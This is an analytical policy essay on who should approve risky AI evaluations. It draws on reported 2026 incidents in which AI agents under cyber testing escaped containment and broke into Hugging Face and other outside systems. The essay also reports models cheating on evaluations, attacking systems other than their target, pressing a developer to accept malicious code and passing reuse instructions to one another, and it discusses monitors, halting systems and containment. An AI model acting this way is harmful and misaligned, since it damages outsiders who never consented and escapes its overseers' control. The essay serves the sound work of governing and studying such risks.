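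Simulations were also a safer way to learn much of the same thing. After the incidents, Anthropic and AISI both used them to reproduce the behaviour with no outsiders involved. But the models usually wrote, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. The original incidents remain better evidence of what agents do to real people, and they also gave researchers the idea for the simulations. Anthropic admits that it had never tested models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. The incidents are therefore worth studying closely, but their value as evidence doesn't justify causing another.

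Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing in it is real. Evaluators who do this can learn more from safe tests and will have less reason to run dangerous ones.

The case for OpenAI's test has a different weakness. ARC's defenders could point out that GPT-4 was about to be released anyway, but OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI could still learn from the test what its future models might be able to do, but it could not use the results to make a release of this model safer. Outsiders also had no way to obtain the model without its safeguards, so the test exposed them to a danger they would not otherwise have faced.

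Hugging Face, the companies in Anthropic's tests, the developer in AISI's test, and the people whose data the agents copied or deleted were all put in danger without their consent. The novices in the Active Site trial, by contrast, had agreed to take part. A cyber test may have no human participants, so an ethics board may never review it, even though the harm to outsiders is direct and doesn't depend on how anyone later uses the results.

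Evaluators can reply that people often accept risks from others without giving individual consent, as pedestrians do with learner drivers. But learner drivers have insurance, an instructor beside them and a licence from a public authority. The people affected by the 2026 tests had none of these protections, and some learned what had happened only when the evaluators told them. At the very least, evaluators owe them a prompt warning, help with repairs and payment for any damage. Anthropic says it is working with the organisations it reached to put things right, which covers the warning and the repairs.

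ARC Evals' 2023 rule required supervisors to stop an agent before it dealt with anyone who had not consented. Under that rule, AISI's most serious run would have ended before the agent sent its first message to the developer. One person cannot follow 1,200 agents or stay alert through a 34-hour run, so evaluators now need software to enforce the same limit. Blocking every connection they have not approved would be safest, because it doesn't require anyone to interpret the agent's reasons. AISI (2026) similarly holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

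Evaluators may still need a real target to answer some questions about realism. They can ask organisations to volunteer, agree on which systems the agents may touch, and have the owner's staff ready to cut the connection. Companies already hire human hackers to attack their systems on similar terms. Volunteers would offer less variety than the open internet, and they would probably have better defences than most organisations. But an agent with unrestricted access can reach almost anyone who is online, and evaluators cannot ask all of those people for permission.

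## Who decides now: company vetoes, outside assessors and the law

In December 2026, the organisation that wants to run a risky test nearly always decides, on the public's behalf, whether it may go ahead. After the summer's accidents, OpenAI gave several of its leaders the power to block a training run and invited four outside groups to examine parts of its safety work. Laws and bills in Europe and the United States cover the most capable models, but none clearly requires a company to get permission before a dangerous test.

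### OpenAI's safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most advanced models. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a company should prepare structured safety documents, ideally amounting to a safety case, before it continues training such a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat a safety case as an argument for deploying a system, but OpenAI wants the argument made earlier, during training. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

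The fullest account of the procedure is in Chinese, in Bu's *OpenAI Issues Safety Guidelines for AI Training*, on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. It has five parts:

1. Staff write the case. It covers how the training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the test environment and the network around it contain the model, and how monitors will catch misbehaviour during the run.
2. Another employee writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
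3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
5. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately begin pausing every affected run.

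A run also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The leaders in charge of a run answer in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incident, according to ITHome's *OpenAI Proposes Safety Guidelines for Frontier AI Training* (2026). OpenAI has begun applying these guidelines and expects to revise them.

The head of safety can now veto a run alone. Previously, under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, and the company's leadership could approve or reject its advice.

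Several vetoes help most when the people who hold them notice different things. Suppose a plan has a fatal flaw and each of three leaders has a 60% chance of spotting it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. But they all read the same document. If there is a 50% chance that it omits the facts that would reveal the flaw, the overall chance drops to about 47%, and adding more leaders could not raise it above 50%. The dissenting report may therefore do more good than the vetoes, as long as its author can get information from outside the document.

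The leaders who run research also have reasons not to look too hard, because they want the model finished. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees e-mailed a warning to top executives months before the July break-in. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. A dissenting report would put such a warning on file and oblige someone to answer it, but people with the same deadlines would still decide whether the answer was good enough. Performance reviews that hold leaders responsible for incidents could give them a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to call them something else.

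The larger gap is that the procedure applies to training runs but apparently not to evaluations. In Bu's account, the guidelines mention evaluations only in a rule that the company must keep tamper-proof logs of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use. A team could apparently run ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the July break-in, on a finished model without writing a safety case. It would need one for a study that used reinforcement learning to make a frontier model more dangerous, as OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning did with weaker models.

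This is a poor way to sort experiments by danger. A day of hacking tests with the safeguards off can put outsiders at more risk than weeks of ordinary training. OpenAI could extend the procedure to such tests with fairly little extra work, because the argument about containment would be much the same for tests and training. The evaluators would only need to add which safeguards they want to remove, what the agents may access and why a safer test wouldn't do.

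### Two pauses, and reviews between stages

OpenAI has paused work on its strongest models at least twice since the break-in. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. ITHome reported the announcement on 29 September, nine days after the pause began.

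By pausing evaluations along with training in September, OpenAI showed that it considers them dangerous enough to stop. Oddly, in the guidelines it published during that pause, it asks for a safety case only for training. Both pauses came after a model had reached something it shouldn't have. A review before the work starts is supposed to catch such problems earlier, but OpenAI does not appear to have said whether any leader has used the veto.

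In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections at each stage of a model's life. It says a model must pass one review before moving from research to staff use, and another before release. During research, the main protection is containment. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

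The agents that attacked Hugging Face together took about one action every 12 seconds, so a halt order would have left them time for only about three more. In July, however, staff took days to realise that the agents needed to be halted.

Reviews come at the end of each stage, but the riskiest tests come before the first review. OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of Astra, one of its recent models, before wider use inside the company, as its global affairs chief explains in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The evaluators therefore had to test a model that the company had not yet cleared for most of its staff. This order is unavoidable because the reviewers need the results, but it means that approval for staff use can't also serve as approval for the earlier tests.

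Anthropic now waits 14 days before anyone can use a newly trained frontier model for research, and has put off its next large training run until at least January 2027, according to EconoTimes. Two weeks is long enough to run many offline tests, even if each takes a day or more, but may not be long enough to read the records properly. One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months because nobody had done so. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a comparable procedure for deciding on risky experiments.

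AISI comes closest to reviewing individual tests, because its evaluators must now justify internet access each time. When it resumed most of its work, AISI reported that it had reorganised how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. But it has not tried to impose anything similar on companies. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices meant to manage them. The institute wants to help the industry agree on better practice, which could later inform formal standards, but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

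Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. In September the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, a long time if a company plans to release a model within weeks.

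### What the outside assessors may see and say

Until recently, companies often let outsiders test only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, also points out that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures. Outsiders who see only the model can't tell, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it.

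On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four groups: Apollo; METR; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that studies models' inner workings.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of its terms |
|---|---|---|
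| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a further study of its monitors is planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |
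| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

The assessors can see more than outsiders normally can. Depending on the project, OpenAI offers source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of a model from different stages of training, according to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will also read the models' raw reasoning, many records of earlier training and tests, and safety case documents. They will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

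The limits on publishing are tighter. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but under Apollo's terms it can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's freedom to describe the limits on its work as essential to the agreement.

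Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. The research model that caused most of the damage in July was internal-only. An assessor bound by the same terms who had found the danger in June could have told OpenAI's executives and the board's committee, which receives the complete report, but not Hugging Face or anyone else outside OpenAI.

Transluce's terms don't mention any power to stop a run or a test either. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI has asked the assessors to check its claims about alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but not to approve experiments in advance. Their findings could still stop work indirectly. OpenAI's guidelines say that certain kinds of new facts must trigger a pause. If Transluce showed that an alignment test misses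 deception, that might qualify, but OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether it did.

Critics mainly object that the access is much narrower than Altman promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. For example, the New York Times found that two people had e-mailed executives about security without success, which no model checkpoint would have revealed.

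EconoTimes reports that Apollo said the terms of its assignment fell short of its standards for a credible embedded assessment, and that Alex Meinke, its head of research, later said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it, but he thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for the company.

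OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Starting small is reasonable when outsiders handle a company's most sensitive models, and Transluce expects broader access in a follow-up early in 2027. But an assessor who may speak only to approved people will learn mostly what the company already knows it should disclose. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. Even if the pilots solve the problem of access, companies might still give the findings little weight.

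### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue the research exemption applies to tests like those of the summer.

The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An agent inside another company's servers is in the real world in the ordinary sense, but a test that was supposed to stay in a sealed environment doesn't fit this definition well. A test in which the evaluators deliberately connect the agent to the internet fits it better. On this reading, a company that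 lost control by accident would have a stronger defence than one that had planned the exposure and perhaps prepared for it, which can't be what legislators wanted. The exemption is also much harder to use for a model that is already on sale.

The European Commission may soon have to take a position. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Since August it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web.

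Before the incidents, OpenAI seems to have read its legal duties as applying mainly to models it had deployed externally. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the AI Act and a Californian law, applies risk assessments to those models and covers internal use only "in some cases", when a model might get round human oversight. An experiment on a model that will never be released could easily fall outside the framework.

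California's law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the means to check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes too quickly for anyone to write good detailed rules yet, but says that California still needs to ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This approach should produce better information about how companies manage risk, but it leaves each company to decide whether to review dangerous experiments at all.

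In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would go further in one respect. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. Large developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. They would also have to report certain events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI:

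- ten or more deaths;
- damage of $100 million;
- a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down;
- a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring;
- a loss of control.

But the duty applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company would probably not have had to report that incident, which the bill's sponsors cite as an example. The draft dates from 13 July, before anyone had publicly connected the attack to a test, which may explain the oversight.

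Some exemption from reporting is sensible because evaluators try to make models misbehave and often succeed. In July AISI found that all five frontier models it tested had tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, in 8% to 14% of cases, and it considered these figures a lower bound. A developer that had to report each attempt would overwhelm the government with paperwork and might run fewer tests. It would be more useful for developers to report totals. For example, in about half of the runs where GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it attacked a system other than the intended target. Officials who had seen that figure might have asked what kept the agents away from other people's systems.

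A better exemption would depend on whether anyone outside the test was affected. Lehane supports a rule of this kind, which would require companies to notify victims promptly and in writing if, during development or evaluation, a model got past another organisation's security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. This rule would have covered Hugging Face. It would probably not have covered the developer whom AISI's agent pressed to accept malicious code, because the developer refused. A good rule would also cover serious attempts, since whether they succeed is partly luck. Notifying victims helps them recover but does not prevent the accident.

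Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to proposing advance permission in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The power to block training might cover an experiment that deliberately makes a model more dangerous, but is unlikely to cover a hacking test of a finished model. The waiting period could help with both, because evaluators would have more time to check their test environments.

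David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. This is a fair worry whenever a company proposes rules it would have to follow, but it is a weaker objection to requiring independent people to approve a company's most dangerous experiments, since that would mainly restrict the company proposing it.

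### Hazard levels for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy paper, proposes treating AI more like nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. Federal agencies, including the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence and health departments, would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels and list the safeguards each level requires. They would base the scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the CDC's biosafety levels. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents.

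*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants.

A common scale would give reviewers a standard to enforce. At present a company can decide both how dangerous its model is and how much protection is enough. But officials could give an untested model only a provisional level. A scale for models would also miss much of what makes an experiment dangerous, because the same model could be nearly harmless in a sealed environment and a serious threat with its filters off and an internet connection. The level for a test should therefore depend on the model, the safeguards removed and what the agent can reach.

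A good check would be to see whether the scale would have kept OpenAI's research model in stricter isolation, or Mythos 5 off the open internet, in the incidents of 2026. The agencies would need to use only what evaluators knew the day before each test, because almost any scale would pass with hindsight.

The paper also proposes placing teams of federal examiners inside the leading AI companies, as is done at large banks and nuclear plants. They would deal only with national security and have full access to facilities and models during development. Unlike OpenAI's present assessors, they wouldn't need the company's consent for access. The paper doesn't specify whether they could stop an experiment. It proposes civil liability for companies that hide serious risks or recklessly ignore warnings, but those proposals concern AI for military and intelligence missions, so they would not obviously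 help a company like Hugging Face.

### Inside and outside judges

People inside a company have advantages in judging its experiments. They know which servers share a network and what last week's agents did, and they can stop a run in minutes. They also don't have to send confidential plans to anyone outside. But their employer wants the results, and often wants a release that depends on those results.

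Insiders who object may also fear for their jobs. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the company's oversight bodies. One of them had helped lead its work on safety cases, and another had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the company's rules as they understood them. They also say the abrupt dismissals left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure how far they could work with outsiders.

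This is one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons, but the effect on other employees is the same whoever was right. The company's procedure depends on someone writing a frank dissenting report about a colleague's project, and a person who fears dismissal will write a milder one. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on contact with outside groups, as the three asked, and by letting the board's committee, rather than the training team's managers, choose who writes each report.

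Outside assessors don't have the same career worries, but they aren't fully independent either. An evaluation group that criticises a company too harshly may lose access to its next model. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, Mowshowitz notes, but a less principled assessor might have been tempted. Government examiners would be harder to buy, but it would be easier to redirect their work, as happened to AISI when the White House intervened.

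Outsiders can also leak information, accidentally or deliberately. Attackers stole a key from METR in August, although it gave access only to public models. Keeping everything inside a company doesn't guarantee secrecy either. Somebody gave the press details of OpenAI's unreleased model designs, and the three former employees say it wasn't them. Most reviews of an experiment don't require the model's weights, which would be worth billions to a thief. A reviewer can judge much of the danger from the plan, the network diagram and the records of earlier runs.

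Delay is a stronger objection to outside review. If review holds up a test for ten days and each day costs the company $50,000, the delay costs $500,000. If the worst plausible accident is a break-in costing $5 million, the review has to lower the chance of it by ten percentage points to pay for itself, which it seldom will. If the accident could cost $1 billion, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points is enough. Outside approval therefore makes sense for a few kinds of test, such as those that connect an unprotected model to the internet or train one to be more dangerous than any that exists. A panel could approve a test environment once for named models and let staff run routine tests inside it. The company shouldn't decide which tests need outside approval, because the panel would then see only what the company chose to send, as happened with the American pathogen reviews.

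Stopping a test is different from approving one, because a mistaken halt usually wastes some time and money, while a mistaken approval can hurt people who had no say. Anyone who sees a serious problem should be able to stop a run, and staff on duty are best placed to do it quickly. Independence matters most when deciding whether to restart, because by then the company has lost time and badly wants to make it up. OpenAI restarted in July before it understood what its agents had done. Someone without a deadline should have made that decision.

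METR's early committee could only advise and criticise, and OpenAI's assessors are in much the same position today. OpenAI could change this without waiting for Congress or the Commission. It could give one outside group the same veto its chief scientist already has, extend that veto to the most dangerous evaluations, and have a different group investigate if something went wrong.

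## What the cases have in common: criteria and a worked calculation

Whoever holds a veto over risky tests needs to know what to ask before using it. The experiments described so far suggest seven questions:

1. Could the result change a decision that somebody has to make?
2. Have the evaluators ruled out safer ways to learn the same thing?
3. Has someone tested the containment?
4. Is there a stopping rule, and will somebody see the warning in time to apply it?
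5. Is there a plan for what the experiment leaves behind and what the team will publish?
6. Does someone with no stake in the result decide whether it goes ahead?
7. Does a date, or an event such as the arrival of a stronger model, trigger a new review?

### Nine experiments against seven questions

The table gives a judgement on each experiment, based on published accounts. "Missed" means that the team's safeguard failed or that the team passed up an obvious chance to use one. "Not asked" means that the accounts give no sign that anyone raised the question beforehand.

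| Experiment | Decision | Safer route | Containment | Stopping rule | Leftovers and publication | Independent judge | New review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu in ferrets, 2011 | Partly | Not asked | Partly | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Toxic molecules, 2022 | Not asked | Not asked | Partly | Not asked | Partly | Not asked | Not asked |
| ARC Evals' replication tests, 2023 | Partly | Met | Partly | Met | Met | Partly | Not asked |
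| Redesigned proteins, 2023–25 | Met | Met | Met | Not asked | Met | Partly | Partly |
| Laboratory novices, 2025 | Partly | Met | Met | Not asked | Met | Partly | Not asked |
| Retrained gpt-oss, 2025 | Met | Partly | Partly | Not asked | Partly | Missed | Not asked |
| OpenAI's cyber tests, 2026 | Partly | Met | Missed | Missed | Not asked | Not asked | Missed |
| Anthropic's cyber tests, 2026 | Met | Met | Missed | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
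| AISI's cyber test, 2026 | Partly | Missed | Missed | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Missed |

None of the nine cases had a fully independent judge or a firm trigger for a new review, and only ARC Evals clearly had a stopping rule. The two experiments with the best containment had nothing dangerous to contain, since the redesigned proteins existed only as computer files and the novices' virus was harmless.

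OpenAI and Anthropic do well on the second question because both meant to run their tests offline. That was the right design, but agents got through OpenAI's barrier, and Anthropic's never existed. Reviewers therefore need both a plan for a safeguard and evidence that it works.

In the cyber tests, nobody seems to have planned for what the agents might leave behind. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company quarantined the research model's weights only after the attack. By then, agents had copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. AISI had to work with the code-sharing site GitHub to remove what AISI's agents had put there.

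OpenAI had a committee above the research teams that could have stepped in. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report on the company's restructuring, describes how OpenAI's nonprofit parent oversees safety decisions through this body, the Safety and Security Committee. But staff decided to let the test continue in June and to restart it in July, and the committee could have intervened only if it knew about the test.

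Some ethicists would object to using the seven questions as a checklist. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, the ethical analysis that NIH commissioned during the funding pause, Selgelid (2016) proposes eight considerations, including the importance of the research question, the fair sharing of risks and benefits, and whether other countries accept the research. Selgelid argues that an experiment can satisfy each to a greater or lesser degree, and that doing very well on one may make up for doing poorly on another. The American health department's 2017 framework instead required a project to meet all eight of its own criteria.

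Selgelid's approach suits questions about value, since importance is a matter of degree. But letting an important question make up for untested containment would be a mistake. Trying to reach an outside website from the test environment takes minutes, so skipping that check gains almost nothing. Reviewers could require the safeguards that take little effort and weigh the other considerations against each other.

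### Twenty cyber runs at three levels of access

After its own incidents, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. A simple calculation shows what the balance depends on. Suppose evaluators plan 20 runs of a new model on a hacking test. They can seal the test off from the internet, let the model reach only approved sites through a filter, or give it open internet access.

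Let H be the harm that people avert if the test detects a dangerous ability, and h the average harm to outsiders from a run in which an agent acts against them. Then:

net benefit = chance of a dangerous ability × chance of detecting it × H − 20 × incident rate × h

Only one input comes from real tests. AISI found incidents in ten runs. One was by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of about 21%. The other inputs are assumptions: a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous ability, the three detection rates, and the incident rates for sealed and filtered tests.

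| | Sealed | Filtered | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting the ability | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Incident rate per run | 0 | 1% | 21% |
| Expected harm averted | 0.14H | 0.17H | 0.18H |
| Expected incident runs out of 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Net benefit | 0.14H | 0.17H − 0.2h | 0.18H − 4.2h |

Open access beats a sealed test if 0.04H is more than 4.2h, so H must exceed about 105h. It beats a filtered test only if 0.01H is more than 4h, so H must exceed about 400h. The filtered test beats the sealed one once H exceeds about 7h. If an average incident costs $5 million, the filter is worthwhile when detecting the ability would avert more than about $33 million of harm, and open access is worthwhile only when that figure exceeds about $2 billion.

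If H is 200h, the sealed test is worth 28h, the open test 31.8h and the filtered test 33.8h. Evaluators who compared only the sealed and open tests would choose the open one, although the filtered test is better than both. The filtered test provides three-quarters of the extra detection that open access does, with about a twentieth of the incidents. Evaluators should therefore compare a risky design with the nearest safer one, because comparing it with the safest possible design, or with no test at all, makes it look better than it is.

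The usual rule about safer alternatives doesn't prevent this mistake. The test in the 2017 framework was whether an "equally effective" method carried less risk, and Selgelid similarly allows a riskier study when the safer one would be less beneficial. A filtered test that detects 85% of dangerous abilities is less effective than one that detects 90%, so the rule would allow open access. A reviewer should instead weigh how much more the evaluators would learn against how much risk they would add.

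### What changes the answer

The threshold of 400h depends heavily on the inputs. The next table changes one of them at a time.

| Change | Open beats filtered only if H exceeds about |
|---|---|
| None | 400h |
| Chance of a dangerous ability is 5% | 1,600h |
| Chance of a dangerous ability is 80% | 100h |
| Filtered test detects 80% | 200h |
| Filtered test detects 89% | 2,000h |
| Open incident rate is 8%, as for all seven of AISI's models together | 140h |
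| Open incident rate is 3%, as for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 run in 35) | 40h |

The difference in detection between filtered and open tests matters as much as the incident rate, but evaluators have much less evidence about it. They could measure it by giving an older model, too weak to hurt anyone, the same tasks with and without the filter. Tests with a filter that let AISI's agents download the tools they needed might have detected nearly as much as open tests.

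The 21% is also less certain than it looks. If the 43 runs had been independent, the result would be consistent with a true rate from about 11% to 35%, which puts the threshold between roughly 210h and 680h. But they weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity. A repeat of the test could therefore have far fewer incidents, or far more.

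This also affects how the incidents are distributed. If runs are independent and the rate is 21%, the chance of completing 20 runs without an incident is only about 1%. If agents copy one another, a series with no incidents is more likely, but when one run goes wrong, several others probably will too. The average number of incidents is the same in both cases, so evaluators who have just had a few series without incidents may think the test is safer than it is.

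A stopping rule would cut the harm considerably. If the evaluators ran the agents one at a time and ended the series after the first incident, the expected number of incidents would drop from 4.2 to just under 1, assuming the runs are independent. But the series would then average fewer than five runs, and evaluators would learn less from those than from 20. If the chance of detection fell from 90% to 85%, the filtered test would be better no matter how large H was.

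Evaluators could also run the filtered test first and open the connection only if that test finds no dangerous ability. Such a result lowers the chance that the model has one from 20% to under 4%. If open access would reveal a third of the abilities that the filtered test missed, it is worth adding only when H exceeds about 350h. This order avoids putting outsiders at risk when the filtered test finds a dangerous ability, but it doesn't make open access much easier to justify.

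Anthropic's incident rate is weak evidence of what agents do when they can reach the internet, because Anthropic meant its tests to be offline and doesn't say how many runs had a working connection. Its first review found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, which is almost 5,000 times lower than AISI's rate for Mythos 5. With that rate, open access would beat a sealed test for almost any value of H.

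The figure is more useful as a rough estimate of how often a supposedly sealed test goes wrong. Using it instead of zero in the "sealed" column adds less than 0.001 expected incidents to a series of 20 runs, but a company that does 141,000 runs should expect several incidents. The estimate is too low for a badly sealed test. OpenAI thought its environment was isolated, but about 700 of its agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

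The choice of tasks matters too. OpenAI found that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Removing them all would make it harder to detect new abilities in stronger models, but evaluators could limit how long agents work on each one and give them an acceptable way to give up.

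### Expected value, precaution and fairness

The calculation so far uses expected value, which means choosing the option with the best average result. Selgelid gives an invented flu example. If a certain gain-of-function experiment is not done, there is a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people, so the expected toll is 10 million. The experiment has a 50% chance of leading to control measures that would cut the deaths to 40 million. But it also adds a 1% chance of a laboratory-made pandemic with a natural-type strain, and a 0.1% chance of one with a worse strain that kills between 1 and 2.5 billion. The expected toll with the experiment is 9.66 million, so under this rule the experiment should go ahead.

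That margin is thin enough that the answer would reverse if the two worst outcomes were a fifth more likely. Estimates can differ by far more than that, and Fouchier's estimate of the risk of a laboratory-made pandemic was millions of times lower than his critics'. Selgelid also thinks a sensible person may turn down a bet that makes money on average. For example, you might be offered a bet on one roll of a die in which you win $20,001 on any number from one to five but lose $100,000 on a six. The average gain is 83 cents, but most people can't afford to lose $100,000.

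Expected value works best when people can repeat a gamble many times and survive every loss. An ordinary break-in during a cyber test fits that description fairly well, because the victim can usually recover and the evaluators can pay for the damage. The escape of a pandemic virus does not fit it, and neither does a cyber test that might disable hospitals across a country.

Precaution gives more weight to such catastrophes. One strict version, called maximin, picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It would forbid the flu experiment, because the worst outcome is 2.5 billion deaths with the experiment and 100 million without it. Selgelid considers this too cautious, since it ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is and what people lose by avoiding it. A rule against any action that might cause serious harm is no better, because, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed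 out, doing nothing may also cause serious harm.

Sunstein's own version applies only to catastrophes, and only when they are likely enough. To try it on the cyber tests, suppose that 1 in 1,000 incident runs causes a catastrophe, and so does 1 in 100 dangerous abilities that nobody detects. With the earlier inputs, the overall chance of a catastrophe is:

- 0.2% with no test;
- 0.06% with a sealed test;
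- 0.05% with a filtered test;
- 0.44% with an open test.

A limit of 0.1% would rule out both the open test and the decision not to test. A limit of 0.01% would rule out every option, a deadlock that the philosopher Steve Clarke has warned about. So precaution helps a reviewer only if the limit leaves at least one option and the reviewer counts the danger of missing an ability as well as the danger of the test. On these assumptions, the filtered test is the safest, though only slightly safer than the sealed one.

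Neither rule depends on who gets hurt. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, and that others may override it only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Selgelid finds this too strict, because some unfairness is unavoidable in a world of rich and poor countries. He would treat a risk as more acceptable the more fairly people share the risks and benefits, and the more reliably they compensate anyone who is harmed.

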